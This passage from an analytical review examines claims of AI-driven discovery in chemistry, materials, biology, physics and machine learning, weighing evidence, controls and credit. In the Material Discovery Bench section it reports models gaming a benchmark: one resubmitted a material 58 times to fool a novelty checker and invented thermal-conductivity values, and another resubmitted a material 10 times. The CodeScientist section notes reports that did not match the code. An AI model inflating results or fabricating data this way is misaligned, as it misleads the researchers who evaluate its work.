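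The result lies somewhere between a new reaction and better conditions. Molecule.one calls it a new one-pot process, which describes it better than the "new reaction" of some news reports. According to Inc. Russia, the process uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. If the yields are good enough, the lower price may matter more to chemists than the missing catalogue entries.

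### Who supplied what

The table divides the work into stages, based on the companies' descriptions and the news reports. "Diagnosis" means working out what the results meant and what to do next.

| Stage | TEMPO project | Nitrogen-deletion project |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chemists named a reaction class and a strategy | The companies asked for a new one-pot reaction |
| Idea | GPT-5.4, with steering from chemists after two phases | Gemini and Maria |
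| Selection | GPT-5.4 ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four | Gemini and Maria chose the direction |
| Plan | GPT-5.4 and Maria, with corrections by chemists | Gemini and Maria, with adjustments by chemists |
| Execution | Robots, with people preparing reagents and supplies | Robots |
| Diagnosis | Maria and GPT-5.4 | Chemists found the fault, then planned the next series with Gemini and Maria |
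| Validation | Chemists repeated 14 pairs by hand | The robotic laboratory ran seven one-pot reactions |

People also wrote the TEMPO manuscript, according to Byrski. The companies call both projects "near-autonomous". That seems fair for execution, but the term fits less well for the stages where a wrong decision would have ended the project. Chemists turned GPT-5.4 away from boric acid and fluoride and found out why the 384 experiments had failed. The table doesn't measure how much each contribution mattered, and a one-sentence comment may have mattered more than a week of robot time.

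### Comparisons that nobody ran

Neither project had a control arm in which chemists worked alone with the same brief and the same number of reactions, which the companies would have needed to measure what the models contributed. Neither project tried a weaker model in the same scaffold, or different prompts. The two projects also can't be used to compare GPT-5.4 with Gemini, because although both used Maria, the brief and the chemistry differed along with the model.

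Maria's contribution is just as uncertain. Molecule.one claims in its advertising that Maria predicts reaction outcomes up to three times as accurately as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a later model than the one used in the TEMPO project. If that is true, much of the chemical skill in both projects may have come from Maria and the reaction data behind it, and a laboratory that connected GPT-5.4 to ordinary robots could get much worse results.

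The robots have enough capacity for a proper test. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* gives their capacity as 12,000 reactions a week, so another screen of 5,000 would take about three days. Getting enough proposals would be harder than running the reactions. If 75% of the model's proposals succeeded and 50% of the chemists' did, a trial would need about 58 proposals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 384 reactions per proposal, each group would need around 22,000 reactions, which would take the laboratory just under two weeks. The chemists who select and correct the proposals should not know which group each one came from.

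A simpler control would have the robots test a standard list of oxidants on the same 96 pairs, without a model. If that list included TEMPO, the screen would presumably show the same effect. The model's contribution would then be choosing which screen to run.

All the companies have an interest in the answer. OpenAI and Google sell access to their models, and Molecule.one licenses Maria to drug companies and AI developers and features both projects at the top of its home page. Every author of the TEMPO preprint works for OpenAI or Molecule.one. Byrski told R&D World that he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had studied together before the project. These ties don't make the chemistry wrong, and the companies published the pairs that TEMPO made worse and the failure of the 384 experiments. But they also chose which projects to announce and how to describe the division of labour,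 so their description of the work as "near-autonomous" deserves more caution than the yields they reported.

Independent replication would show whether the chemical results hold, but it would not settle the question of credit. In June OpenAI said that this test was still to come, and the reports on the nitrogen-deletion project mention no replication. Some details of the TEMPO work will be hard for outsiders to check, because the method for converting the robots' measurements into yields is confidential and left out of the supporting information, and Byrski said that there was no plan to release the raw data. The missing method matters more for the number of pairs with yields above 30% than for the comparison with and without TEMPO, because an error in how strongly a product absorbs light should change both yields in the comparison by the same proportion.

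Any well-equipped chemistry laboratory could repeat the bench experiments, which do not depend on that method. However, the instructions give inconsistent doses of TEMPO for the ten additional boronic acids. The preprint gives two molecules per molecule of sulfonamide, while the written procedure gives one and lists a matching weight. A chemist repeating the work would have to ask which is right or try both.

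## Compounds and materials proposed by computation

Few research groups have a robotic laboratory that can run thousands of reactions a week. Most compounds and materials that AI systems propose are therefore tested first, and often only, in computer simulations. Simulations take few enough resources that a scaffold can score hundreds of candidates, but they only predict how a substance would behave if somebody made it.

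### Propose, score and revise

Usually, a model proposes a structure, such as a molecule written as a line of text or a crystal written as a list of atoms and their positions. Programs then check that the structure is valid (for instance, that no atom has too many bonds) and predict its properties. The scaffold returns the scores to the model, which revises its proposal or tries another.

*El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of Toronto that runs such pipelines for drug discovery. In one test, it looked for molecules that would bind more strongly to the enzyme PGK2 than to its close relative PGK1. The prompt gave the selection rules and an instruction to continue until at least five molecules had passed. Three of the 181 molecules produced in the first round passed, as did two of the 188 produced in the second.

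Of the 369 molecules, 76 met the criteria for drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and the absence of troublesome chemical groups. In simulation, 58 of these touched a chosen part of the enzyme's pocket. Only five had a predicted affinity score for PGK2 at least 0.477 above their score for PGK1. This threshold was evidently meant to require binding three times as strong, since 0.477 is the base-10 logarithm of 3.

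PocketXMol, a generative model separate from the language model, designed these molecules to fit the pocket, and other specialised programs predicted how they would bind. The language model ran the tools and applied the user's criteria. Boltz-2, which produced the affinity scores, also estimated the chance that each molecule binds to PGK2 at all, and its estimates for the five selected molecules ranged from 17% to 37%. If those estimates are accurate, one or two of the five would bind. Müller and colleagues plan to test them in the laboratory.

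### What the scores estimate

For materials, the standard method is density functional theory, or DFT. It estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms from its electron density at each point, which takes much less computing than tracking how every electron affects every other. A program can shift the atoms slightly and recalculate to estimate how stiff the material is and how well it conducts heat. It can also test for dynamic stability, meaning that atoms pushed slightly out of place return to where they were.

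Dynamic stability is a weak requirement. Diamond has it, but at ordinary pressure graphite has a slightly lower energy, and carbon condensing from a hot vapour mostly forms graphite or soot. A stricter test compares a material's energy with that of the lowest-energy combination of other substances containing the same elements. Even a material that passes this test may be impossible to make, because the ingredients may form something else first. According to *From prediction to realization*, AI had identified millions of structures that should pass this test, but laboratories had made only several hundred of them when the paper was published.

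For drugs, a common first test is docking. A program tries a molecule in many positions in a protein's pocket and scores the fit, usually in kilocalories per mole, with lower scores for stronger predicted binding. If the scores were exact binding energies, two molecules with energies ΔG₁ and ΔG₂ would differ in binding strength by

K₁ / K₂ = e^((ΔG₁ − ΔG₂) / RT),

where *K* is the concentration at which half the protein has a molecule bound to it, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, a difference of 1.36 kilocalories per mole would mean a tenfold difference in binding. Real docking scores are much rougher, partly because most docking programs simplify the effects of water and the protein's movement.

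For TBXT, a protein involved in a rare bone cancer, Müller and colleagues docked 34 molecules that their agent had selected and 39 that human experts had bought for testing. The median scores were close, at −7.3 for the agent's molecules and −7.5 for the experts'. Both groups scored better than five published molecules whose binding had been measured in experiments. Both searches may have found better binders, or they may have selected molecules that docking programs score too favourably. The agent's molecules were also more drug-like by a standard formula, scoring 0.69 against 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues attribute this mainly to the constraints they had given the agent.

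A molecule can also score well when it is placed in the wrong part of the protein. The agent ranked 105 candidates for ThiL, a bacterial enzyme. Boltz-2 had placed the molecule with the highest predicted affinity about 27 ångströms from the site where the enzyme's natural substrate binds, far outside the pocket. The agent checked positions as well as scores, so it did not rank this molecule first.

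Slower simulations of the change in binding energy between two related molecules can be more accurate. The agent's calculations correctly predicted the direction of the change for four of five pairs of known inhibitors of the enzyme TYK2. The average error was 1.12 kilocalories per mole, equivalent to a factor of 6.6 in binding strength. The simulations were very short, and longer ones might be more accurate.

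Sometimes the agent misunderstands a correct score. While designing relatives of known inhibitors of AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics, the agent mistook a column of drug-likeness values for a measure of similarity to those inhibitors and used it to rank candidates. Müller and colleagues found the mistake and acknowledge that the shortlist is not evidence of a successful similarity search. A clearer column name might have prevented the error.

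In *TeLLAgent*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a pair of agents 30 specialised tools and asked them for a new material for organic solar cells. The team then made the molecule the system selected, and a cell containing it converted 16.44% of the light's energy into electricity. This is a respectable result, since the best organic cells reach around 20%, but one success doesn't establish how often such proposals work.

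### Testing a shared memory

The main new part of El Agente Fármaco is its shared memory, a database called Fármaco Atlas. It stores molecules, protein structures and results, with a record of how the system obtained each one. To predict the toxicity of 200 molecules, for example, the agent describes the group instead of copying all 200 into a tool request. The scaffold turns the description into a database query, runs the calculation on every match and returns a short summary. The agent can look up individual results later.

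Müller and colleagues compared three scaffolds on 22 tasks, such as filtering molecules, finding pockets and proposing synthesis routes. The first gave an agent scientific tools and the database. The second gave the same agent the same tools as plain tool calls, which put the results directly into the model's input. The third was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could write its own programs and use the same software. All three ran GPT-6 Sol and attempted each task three times. GPT-6.1 Sol judged every attempt in three separate sessions.

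| Measure | With database | Plain tool calls | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 8.67 | 8.30 | 8.41 |
| 95% interval | 8.27–9.03 | 7.76–8.79 | 7.89–8.91 |
| Judging sessions that gave a pass | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Median size of largest input, in tokens | 21,718 | 26,731 | 34,674 |
| Median model cost per run | $0.195 | $0.150 | $0.296 |
| Median time per run | 243 s | 154 s | 210 s |

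The database version scored highest, but the intervals overlap. The overlap is weaker evidence against a difference than it may seem, because the intervals partly reflect differences in task difficulty. All three scaffolds had the same tasks, so comparing scores task by task would be more sensitive. The gap in pass rates is larger, at 14 percentage points. However, the three judging sessions for each run assessed the same work, so the comparison uses 66 runs per scaffold, not 198. Even if those runs were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 8 points.

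The AI judge is another source of doubt. When Sun and colleagues had human experts and AI models evaluate answers about solar-cell materials, the models missed severe factual errors in GPT-5's answers to three of the 12 questions. The judge for El Agente Fármaco was better equipped: it had detailed criteria for some tasks and could open the saved files and repeat calculations. But it came from the same family as the model it was judging, and Müller and colleagues say that running it inside Codex may have favoured Codex's answers. Having chemists grade a sample of the runs, without telling them which scaffold produced each one, could help check for both problems.

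Müller and colleagues also gave the agent the same series of AmpC requests with and without its memory database, this time using GPT-5.5. Selecting 50 compounds from a table of 1,521 cost $0.78 with the database and $2.03 without it. But a search for related molecules, which took many small steps, cost $3.76 with the database and $1.09 without. Over the whole series, the database version cost 20% more and took about twice as long. These totals are rough because each version ran only once, and the agent happened to choose docking settings that needed less computation when it had no database.

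The database supplied no chemistry that the plain tools lacked, so any improvement in the answers must have come from how the scaffold handled queries and results, including how much of them the model had to read at once. That advantage may grow in searches of many thousands of molecules, which the 22 tasks did not include.

### Five hundred candidates and one plausible recipe

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether models can propose materials that somebody could make. The task is to find a better insulator for computer chips. Stacking memory directly on a processor would save energy, but the insulating layers between them trap heat. A candidate must have a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin, about 14 times that of the traditional insulator, silicon dioxide. It must also be dynamically stable and stiff enough, with a dielectric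 constant below 10.

The scaffold lets a model work for 30 to 100 million tokens and submit many materials. A program checks whether each material is new, and a grader recalculates its thermal properties. The model must also write a recipe for depositing the material as a thin film. Another language model grades the recipe against criteria written by specialists in film deposition, who also reviewed its grading.

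GPT-5.6 Sol found the most materials that passed the simulations, an average of 4.0 per run. Only one material from the seven models tested had a plausible recipe, and GPT-5.6 Sol found that one too. The leaderboard lists these two figures side by side, but the second is a total over all runs, not an average. Success rates among the graded recipes are easier to interpret.

| Model | New materials submitted | Recipe critically flawed | Could be tried, but unlikely to work | Plausible |
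|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 160 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 222 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The one plausible recipe is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at synthesis. If every recipe in the table were equally likely to be the plausible one, it would have a 16% chance of coming from GPT-5.6 Sol. "Plausible" also means only that a reviewer would attempt the recipe, and the company was still trying to make the material. The model's smaller share of critically flawed recipes is more convincing evidence.

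The most common fault was that a recipe had no reasonable way to form the intended structure. This fits the diamond example, since the simulations require only that the atoms stay in place once arranged, not that they would ever settle into that arrangement. A scaffold could instead start with materials that laboratories already know how to deposit and let the model make small changes. That would probably give fewer surprising candidates but more that someone could make. The grader's designers could also check whether it is too strict by mixing recipes that have already worked in a laboratory with the models' recipes.

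The models also inflated their results. In an early run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of the same repeating crystal, which the novelty checker treated as new. Claude Opus 5 resubmitted one material 10 times in a run. A count of candidates is therefore reliable only if the checker recognizes duplicates. In another run, Fable 5 made up the thermal conductivity in 15 submissions in a row, even though it had been told to provide measured values and warned that the grader would recalculate them.

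Discovered Materials, a company with a commercial interest in this search, claims that new insulators could make chips ten times better. It has publicly released its more than 500 candidates, so other researchers can repeat the simulations and judge the materials.

### Weak answers and successful searches

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a model has to know a subject well before it can search it, as the recipe results might suggest. Its Scientific Discovery Evaluation has 1,125 questions in 43 research areas, plus eight projects that draw on the same areas. In each project, a model proposes the candidates for an evolutionary search.

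The mismatch was clearest for transition metal complexes, in which smaller molecules called ligands surround a metal atom. No model did well on the questions about these complexes, yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each needed no more than 100 proposals to find the most polarisable of 1.37 million, meaning the one whose electrons an electric field shifts most easily. A hundred random proposals would have about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including it.

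Random choice is too easy a comparison, however, because the models saw scores as they went. Suppose a complex had four positions and 34 possible ligands for each, or 1.34 million combinations. If each ligand added a fixed amount to the score, changing one position at a time would find the best complex in 133 tests, without any knowledge of chemistry. The real problem is harder because ligands affect one another, but the scores may still have guided the models' search in a similar way.

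The results depended on the model as well as the feedback, since GPT-5's chat version, which does not reason at length before answering, did worse in the same search. Song and colleagues conclude that exact knowledge of how structure affects properties matters less than identifying which changes improve them. A model may predict that large ligands with loosely held electrons raise polarisability even if it cannot calculate the value for any complex.

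The questions also tested different knowledge, such as oxidation states, spin states and redox potentials, and there were only 18 of them. Low scores on them therefore do not show that the models lacked knowledge useful for the search. The successful search does not prove that the models already had that knowledge either, because they could have learned what worked from the scores their proposals received. Replacing the ligands' names and structures with arbitrary labels, as the reactor study did with its chemicals, would help to separate these two explanations. If the models then needed many more proposals, their chemical knowledge had been helping.

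Retrosynthesis, or working backwards from a molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy, showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the questions, but no model beat traditional software at planning complete routes. Choosing a sensible step from a list is easier than writing a whole route in which every molecule is valid, partly because errors accumulate over the steps.

The older GPT-4o did best at planning routes, even though it averaged 49% across all the question areas, compared with 66% for GPT-5, according to the study's supplement, *Supplementary Information for "Evaluating LLMs in Scientific Discovery"*. GPT-5 did worse at this task mainly because it wrote more invalid molecules. As with GPT-OSS-120B's malformed tool calls, a different scaffold might recover some of the missing performance, for instance one that checks each molecule and asks for a correction. Song and colleagues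 used only one search method and one prompting procedure, so their project scores may also underestimate what the models can do.

In other projects, question scores better predicted how well the models searched. The models answered questions about quantum and condensed matter physics poorly, and only DeepSeek-R1 beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm at finding the lowest-energy arrangement of interacting magnets. A low question score is a reason to expect poor search results, but trying the search takes little effort if a reliable program can score the results.

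### How claims of new materials fail

Making a material does not prove that it is new. The best-known dispute over this concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. It used computed stability data, published recipes and machine learning to choose and plan its experiments. On 29 November 2023 its designers announced that it had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, according to the abstract in QxMD, an index of research papers.

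Chemists at Princeton and University College London soon challenged the claim. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the compounds and the X-ray evidence for them, and concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in a disordered form.

In an ordered compound, each kind of atom has its own positions in the crystal, while in a disordered one, two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. A standard DFT calculation must assign a definite atom to each position, so it usually predicts an ordered compound. It also leaves out the effect of temperature, which favours disorder. Randomly mixing equal numbers of two kinds of atom lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per shared position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If the ordered version is lower in energy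 by 0.05 electronvolts per shared position, the disordered version is more stable above about 560 °C, and furnaces for making such powders often run hotter than that.

The A-Lab identified its products from the pattern of peaks that X-rays produce when they scatter off a powder. Atomic ordering may add only a few weak peaks to this pattern, so software can mistake a disordered product for the ordered target. The system would then report a known compound as new.

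The A-Lab team later published *Author Correction*, which *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) dates to 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They removed one further compound from the discussion because the training data had included it by mistake, which seems to explain why the count is 40 instead of 41. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

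The correction largely concedes the objection about novelty but defends most of the syntheses. The 36 confirmed successes are consistent with the estimate that two thirds of the compounds were already known, because a laboratory can make a known compound correctly. It is harder to determine whether each product has the predicted ordered structure, and powder X-ray patterns may not be enough to do so. The correction does not specify how many of the 36 were new to science.

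As with the 39 compounds from the nitrogen-deletion project, a claim of novelty depends on where the researchers looked. For materials, they also need to search for disordered versions, which databases may list under a different formula. The same problem may affect AI models that generate crystals directly. Juelsholt claims in the title of a 2026 paper, cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, that Microsoft's MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset". Developers can check for this before any laboratory work by searching their training data, provided the search can match an ordered prediction to a disordered entry.

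## Reported discoveries in biology, physics and machine learning

The A-Lab team and its critics disagreed about whether the compounds were new. In biology, the main disputes over AI discoveries have been about where the ideas came from, because the models may have had access to earlier work on the same questions.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, launched in February 2025, is a scaffold of several agents that run on Gemini models. A scientist types in a research goal and receives a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), a supervisor agent assigns the work, some agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise the hypotheses. A model then compares the hypotheses two at a time in a tournament, sometimes after a simulated debate.

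The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two hypotheses have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected probability that the first wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. Another agent rewrites the top hypotheses, and the new versions join the old ones in what *HypoEvolve* (2026) calls an expanding pool. A meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and passes them to the other agents for the next round.

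A high rating means only that a model tends to prefer the hypothesis. GPT-4o's ratings of MOOSE-Chem's hypotheses were almost useless for identifying the best ones, so a ranking produced by debate needs to be tested separately against experiments.

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London ran one such test. They study stretches of DNA that travel between bacteria inside protein shells, and they wanted to know how the same DNA could turn up in very different species. The shells need tails to get the DNA into a cell but have none of their own. The group had found, but not yet published, that the shells attach to tails from many different phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The tail then determines which species the DNA can enter. The researchers put the question to the co-scientist, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis was essentially the same as their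 finding.

New Scientist soon reported that the researchers had given the system a paper their group published in 2023 on how these elements take tails from phages. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces. The system only had to infer that the supply of tails was wider than the group had first assumed. That step was useful, and the group had missed it at first, but it is much smaller than working out the mechanism from nothing.

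Comparing the co-scientist's two days with the group's years of research is also misleading, because the group spent much of that time on experiments, which the co-scientist did not do. A better comparison would be to give biologists from other laboratories the same question and papers and ask for their best guesses. Running the system again without the 2023 paper would show how much its answer depended on that paper.

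In another of Google's biological tests, the co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some worked on cells in the laboratory, but many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such evidence supports only the claim that the system generated candidates that passed laboratory tests in a setting guided by experts.

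### Cheaper proteins from an automated laboratory

In the gene-transfer case, researchers had finished the experiments before the model made its proposal. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 could learn from new experiments. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of inside living cells. The mixture contains salts, sugars, energy sources and many other ingredients, and changing one can alter the best amount of another.

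GPT-5 proposed recipes, a program checked that the robots could carry them out, and Ginkgo's laboratory made and measured them. The results went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes. According to OpenAI, the cost of making the test protein fell to about $422 per gram, 40% below the best published figure.

The protein glows green, so a machine can use its brightness to estimate how much each recipe produced. That makes it nearly as convenient a target as a mathematical problem with an automatic scorer. Measuring a protein that does not glow could take much longer. OpenAI acknowledged that the result covered only one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocol.

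The highest measurement among so many recipes is probably too high, as in the searches with noisy evaluators. If all 36,000 recipes were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 10%, the highest would be about 42% too high. Repeat measurements of the winning recipes are therefore better evidence than the original screen.

The setup also changed during the project. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 beat the published cost within three rounds of receiving a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. The papers may have supplied good starting recipes, or the computer may have helped the model analyse its data, and by then it also had results from earlier rounds. GPT-5 found better conditions for a known process, which standard optimisation programs have long been good at. Giving one of these programs the same starting recipes and the same number of reactions would show how much GPT-5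 contributed.

### The disputed enzyme system

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system raises a harder problem, because nobody outside the company can tell exactly what the model had seen. Anthropic formed a biology group in spring 2026 to look for unknown molecular machinery in DNA databases. On 23 September, the company announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

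The scientists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and used around 210 million tokens. They examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them down to about 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 for detailed reports. That is only about 1,000 tokens per enzyme, so ordinary search software probably did most of the early filtering.

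One agent noticed that a short sequence repeated at regular intervals beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for an earlier description. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was its association with the repeats and with a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

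According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, people then checked part of the finding by reanalysing data from a 2022 experiment on a phage called SA1, where they found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. They also put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli*, which produced small RNAs from them. This is good evidence that cells transcribe the repeats. But Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that it copies these RNAs into DNA, so describing ART as a possible gene editor is still speculation.

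Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, says that the group had studied these enzymes for four years and had used Claude for the last three, sharing key findings with it. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre told the Anadolu news agency that Claude also had access to parts of the group's Google Drive and Slack messages, and that Claude's finding and the group's involved the same genes in the same viruses. The group calls the systems "jumbotrons" and had not published its findings on them. Mestre also disputes the comparison with CRISPR.

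Anthropic denies training its models on users' conversations, according to The Irish Times, and Mestre does not claim to have proof that it did. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he considers it more plausible that the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He went further in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, raising the possibility, without offering proof, that Anthropic's scientists already knew of these sequences and steered the agents towards them with prepared data.

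A coincidence is also possible. The DNA sequences were public, and anyone who looked beside the right gene could have seen the repeats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. If several groups were searching the same enzyme family, two could easily have reached the same enzyme.

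Researchers could test whether Claude remembered the answer by taking the version of the model that ran the search, switching off its tools, naming the enzyme gene and asking what lies beside it. An accurate description of the repeats would suggest that the model had seen them in training. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence that it had not, since the model could have knowledge that the question failed to draw out. Anthropic could also search its training data for Mestre's drafts.

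Even if nothing leaked, the prompt pointed the agents to one family of enzymes, and some bacteria were already known to use members of that family to defend themselves against viruses. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. At Anthropic, the same team trains Claude in biology and runs the laboratory. Training may therefore have given Claude some of the scientists' judgement about what is interesting before anyone wrote the prompt.

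The search is more impressive if few of the 3,500 candidates were interesting systems. A random choice of 20 would include any particular candidate only 0.6% of the time. But if 100 candidates were equally worth announcing, a random choice of 20 would include at least one of them 44% of the time. Biologists could estimate how many there were by studying a random sample of the candidates the agents rejected. That would cost far more than the original search, because each one might take an expert weeks to study.

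### A formula for gluons

In theoretical physics, a model can propose a formula and people can check it without a laboratory. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), by a group of physicists working with OpenAI, concerns collisions between gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists use a number called an amplitude to calculate how likely an outcome is, and the tree amplitude is the simplest contribution to it. Each gluon has a positive or negative helicity, which describes how its spin lines up with its motion. Physicists had generally assumed that the tree amplitude is zero when more than three gluons are involved and exactly one has negative helicity.

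*The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) sets out the usual argument that the answer is zero. The calculation multiplies an intermediate quantity by the square of one gluon's momentum, which is zero because gluons have no mass. The product is therefore zero if the intermediate quantity is finite. But in a special alignment called the half-collinear regime, that quantity also has zeros in its denominator, so the argument fails. This alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions. It does not occur for real particles in ordinary spacetime, so no collider can test the result directly.

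According to OpenAI, the physicists had worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the expressions grew rapidly longer with each added gluon. They gave these expressions to GPT-5.2 Pro, which simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), a follow-up about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, contains formulas short enough to illustrate this kind of simplification. The symbol [*ij*] stands for a number calculated from the momenta of particles *i* and *j*, and swapping the two particles changes its sign. For four gravitons, the amplitude apart from a standard factor is

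*M* = ½ ( |[12]| |[34]| + |[13]| |[24]| + |[14]| |[23]| ).

Suppose [21] = 1, [31] = 2 and [32] = 3. Conservation of momentum then gives |[14]| = 3, |[24]| = 2 and |[34]| = 5, so *M* = ½ (1×5 + 2×2 + 3×3) = 9. For values like these, the whole expression reduces to ([21] + [31])[32], which is also (1 + 2) × 3 = 9. With five gravitons, the full expression has 44 terms, but in a similar region it reduces to

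([21] + [31] + [41]) ([32] + [42]) [43].

Reducing 44 terms to three factors is harder than guessing the formula for six gravitons, which a reader can do after seeing the two short formulas together.

The gluon formula needed a proof because a pattern that holds for small cases can fail for larger ones. For example, straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but six points give at most 31, not 32. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.2 in a scaffold worked on the problem for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The physicists then checked the formula against a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones, and against a theorem about what happens when one gluon's energy approaches zero.

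The gluon formula has the clearest division of labour of these results. People found the exception to the usual argument and supplied exact data, from which the model generalised. The physicists could confirm the answer without trusting the model or OpenAI. But the account does not show whether GPT-5.2 Pro could have found the exception itself. Researchers could test this by asking a model trained before the paper came out whether these amplitudes are always zero, first without hints and then with the six-gluon calculations. The 12-hour proof also does not show what the scaffold added, because OpenAI did not report the same internal model's attempts without it.

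### Research on AI by AI

Machine learning seems well suited to automated research because an agent can write and run the experiments itself. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CodeScientist* with a scaffold from the Allen Institute for AI. The scaffold ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and studied how AI agents behave in simulated worlds, such as text games about cooking.

People supplied 57 recent papers and ten pieces of example code. They included the code because nearly all the ideas from an early version had been too complex or too vague to carry out. For each batch of ideas, the scaffold gave the model two randomly chosen papers and a summary of the code, then prompted it to combine or extend what it found in them. People picked 50 ideas from a large pool and could add two or three sentences of advice to each. The model then wrote a plan, tried a small version of the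 experiment, fixed errors and ran the full version.

The scaffold attempted each idea five times and compared the results. Repetition helps because random variation can make a useless idea look successful. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in five attempts is 23%, but the chance of three or more is only about 0.1%. Repetition protects less against a mistake in the plan, because all five attempts follow it.

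The system reported 19 discoveries from these 250 runs. Outside reviewers read the reports, and the team then examined the code and tried to replicate the results. Six of the 19 were at least minimally sound and incrementally novel. Jansen and colleagues found that a report could differ a lot from what the code had done, so reviewers who read only the reports would have missed some errors.

The runs cost $4.23 each on average and about $1,060 in total, or $176 per accepted discovery. These figures leave out the time people spent choosing ideas and checking results, which was probably worth much more. Without the short comments from experts, the number of acceptable discoveries fell by about a third, but that is a difference of only about two discoveries, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

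CodeScientist could choose from many questions and needed only a few to succeed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the questions in advance. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the work. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

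The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. The unpublished papers were a good choice because the agents could not look up the answers. The authors also knew the questions better than ordinary reviewers would, although they might have undervalued an approach unlike their own.

Two failures are weak evidence about the overall success rate, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both attempts 25% of the time. The finding about engineering is more informative because it shows where the agents struggled. They could build and run experiments, so better coding tools would probably not have changed the result. A researcher who told them after two days that an approach looked unpromising might have changed it, as the chemists' comments did in the TEMPO project. Kirgis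 and colleagues could test this by repeating the evaluation with one short comment from an original author.

### What each setup supplied

These projects differ most in how much of the idea came from people. The table covers the main part of each project.

| Project | Source of the idea | Source of the data | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene transfer | Co-scientist, from published pieces | Earlier papers, including the group's own | The group's unpublished experiments |
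| Cell-free proteins | People set the goal, and GPT-5 chose recipes | Ginkgo's robotic laboratory | Measured brightness |
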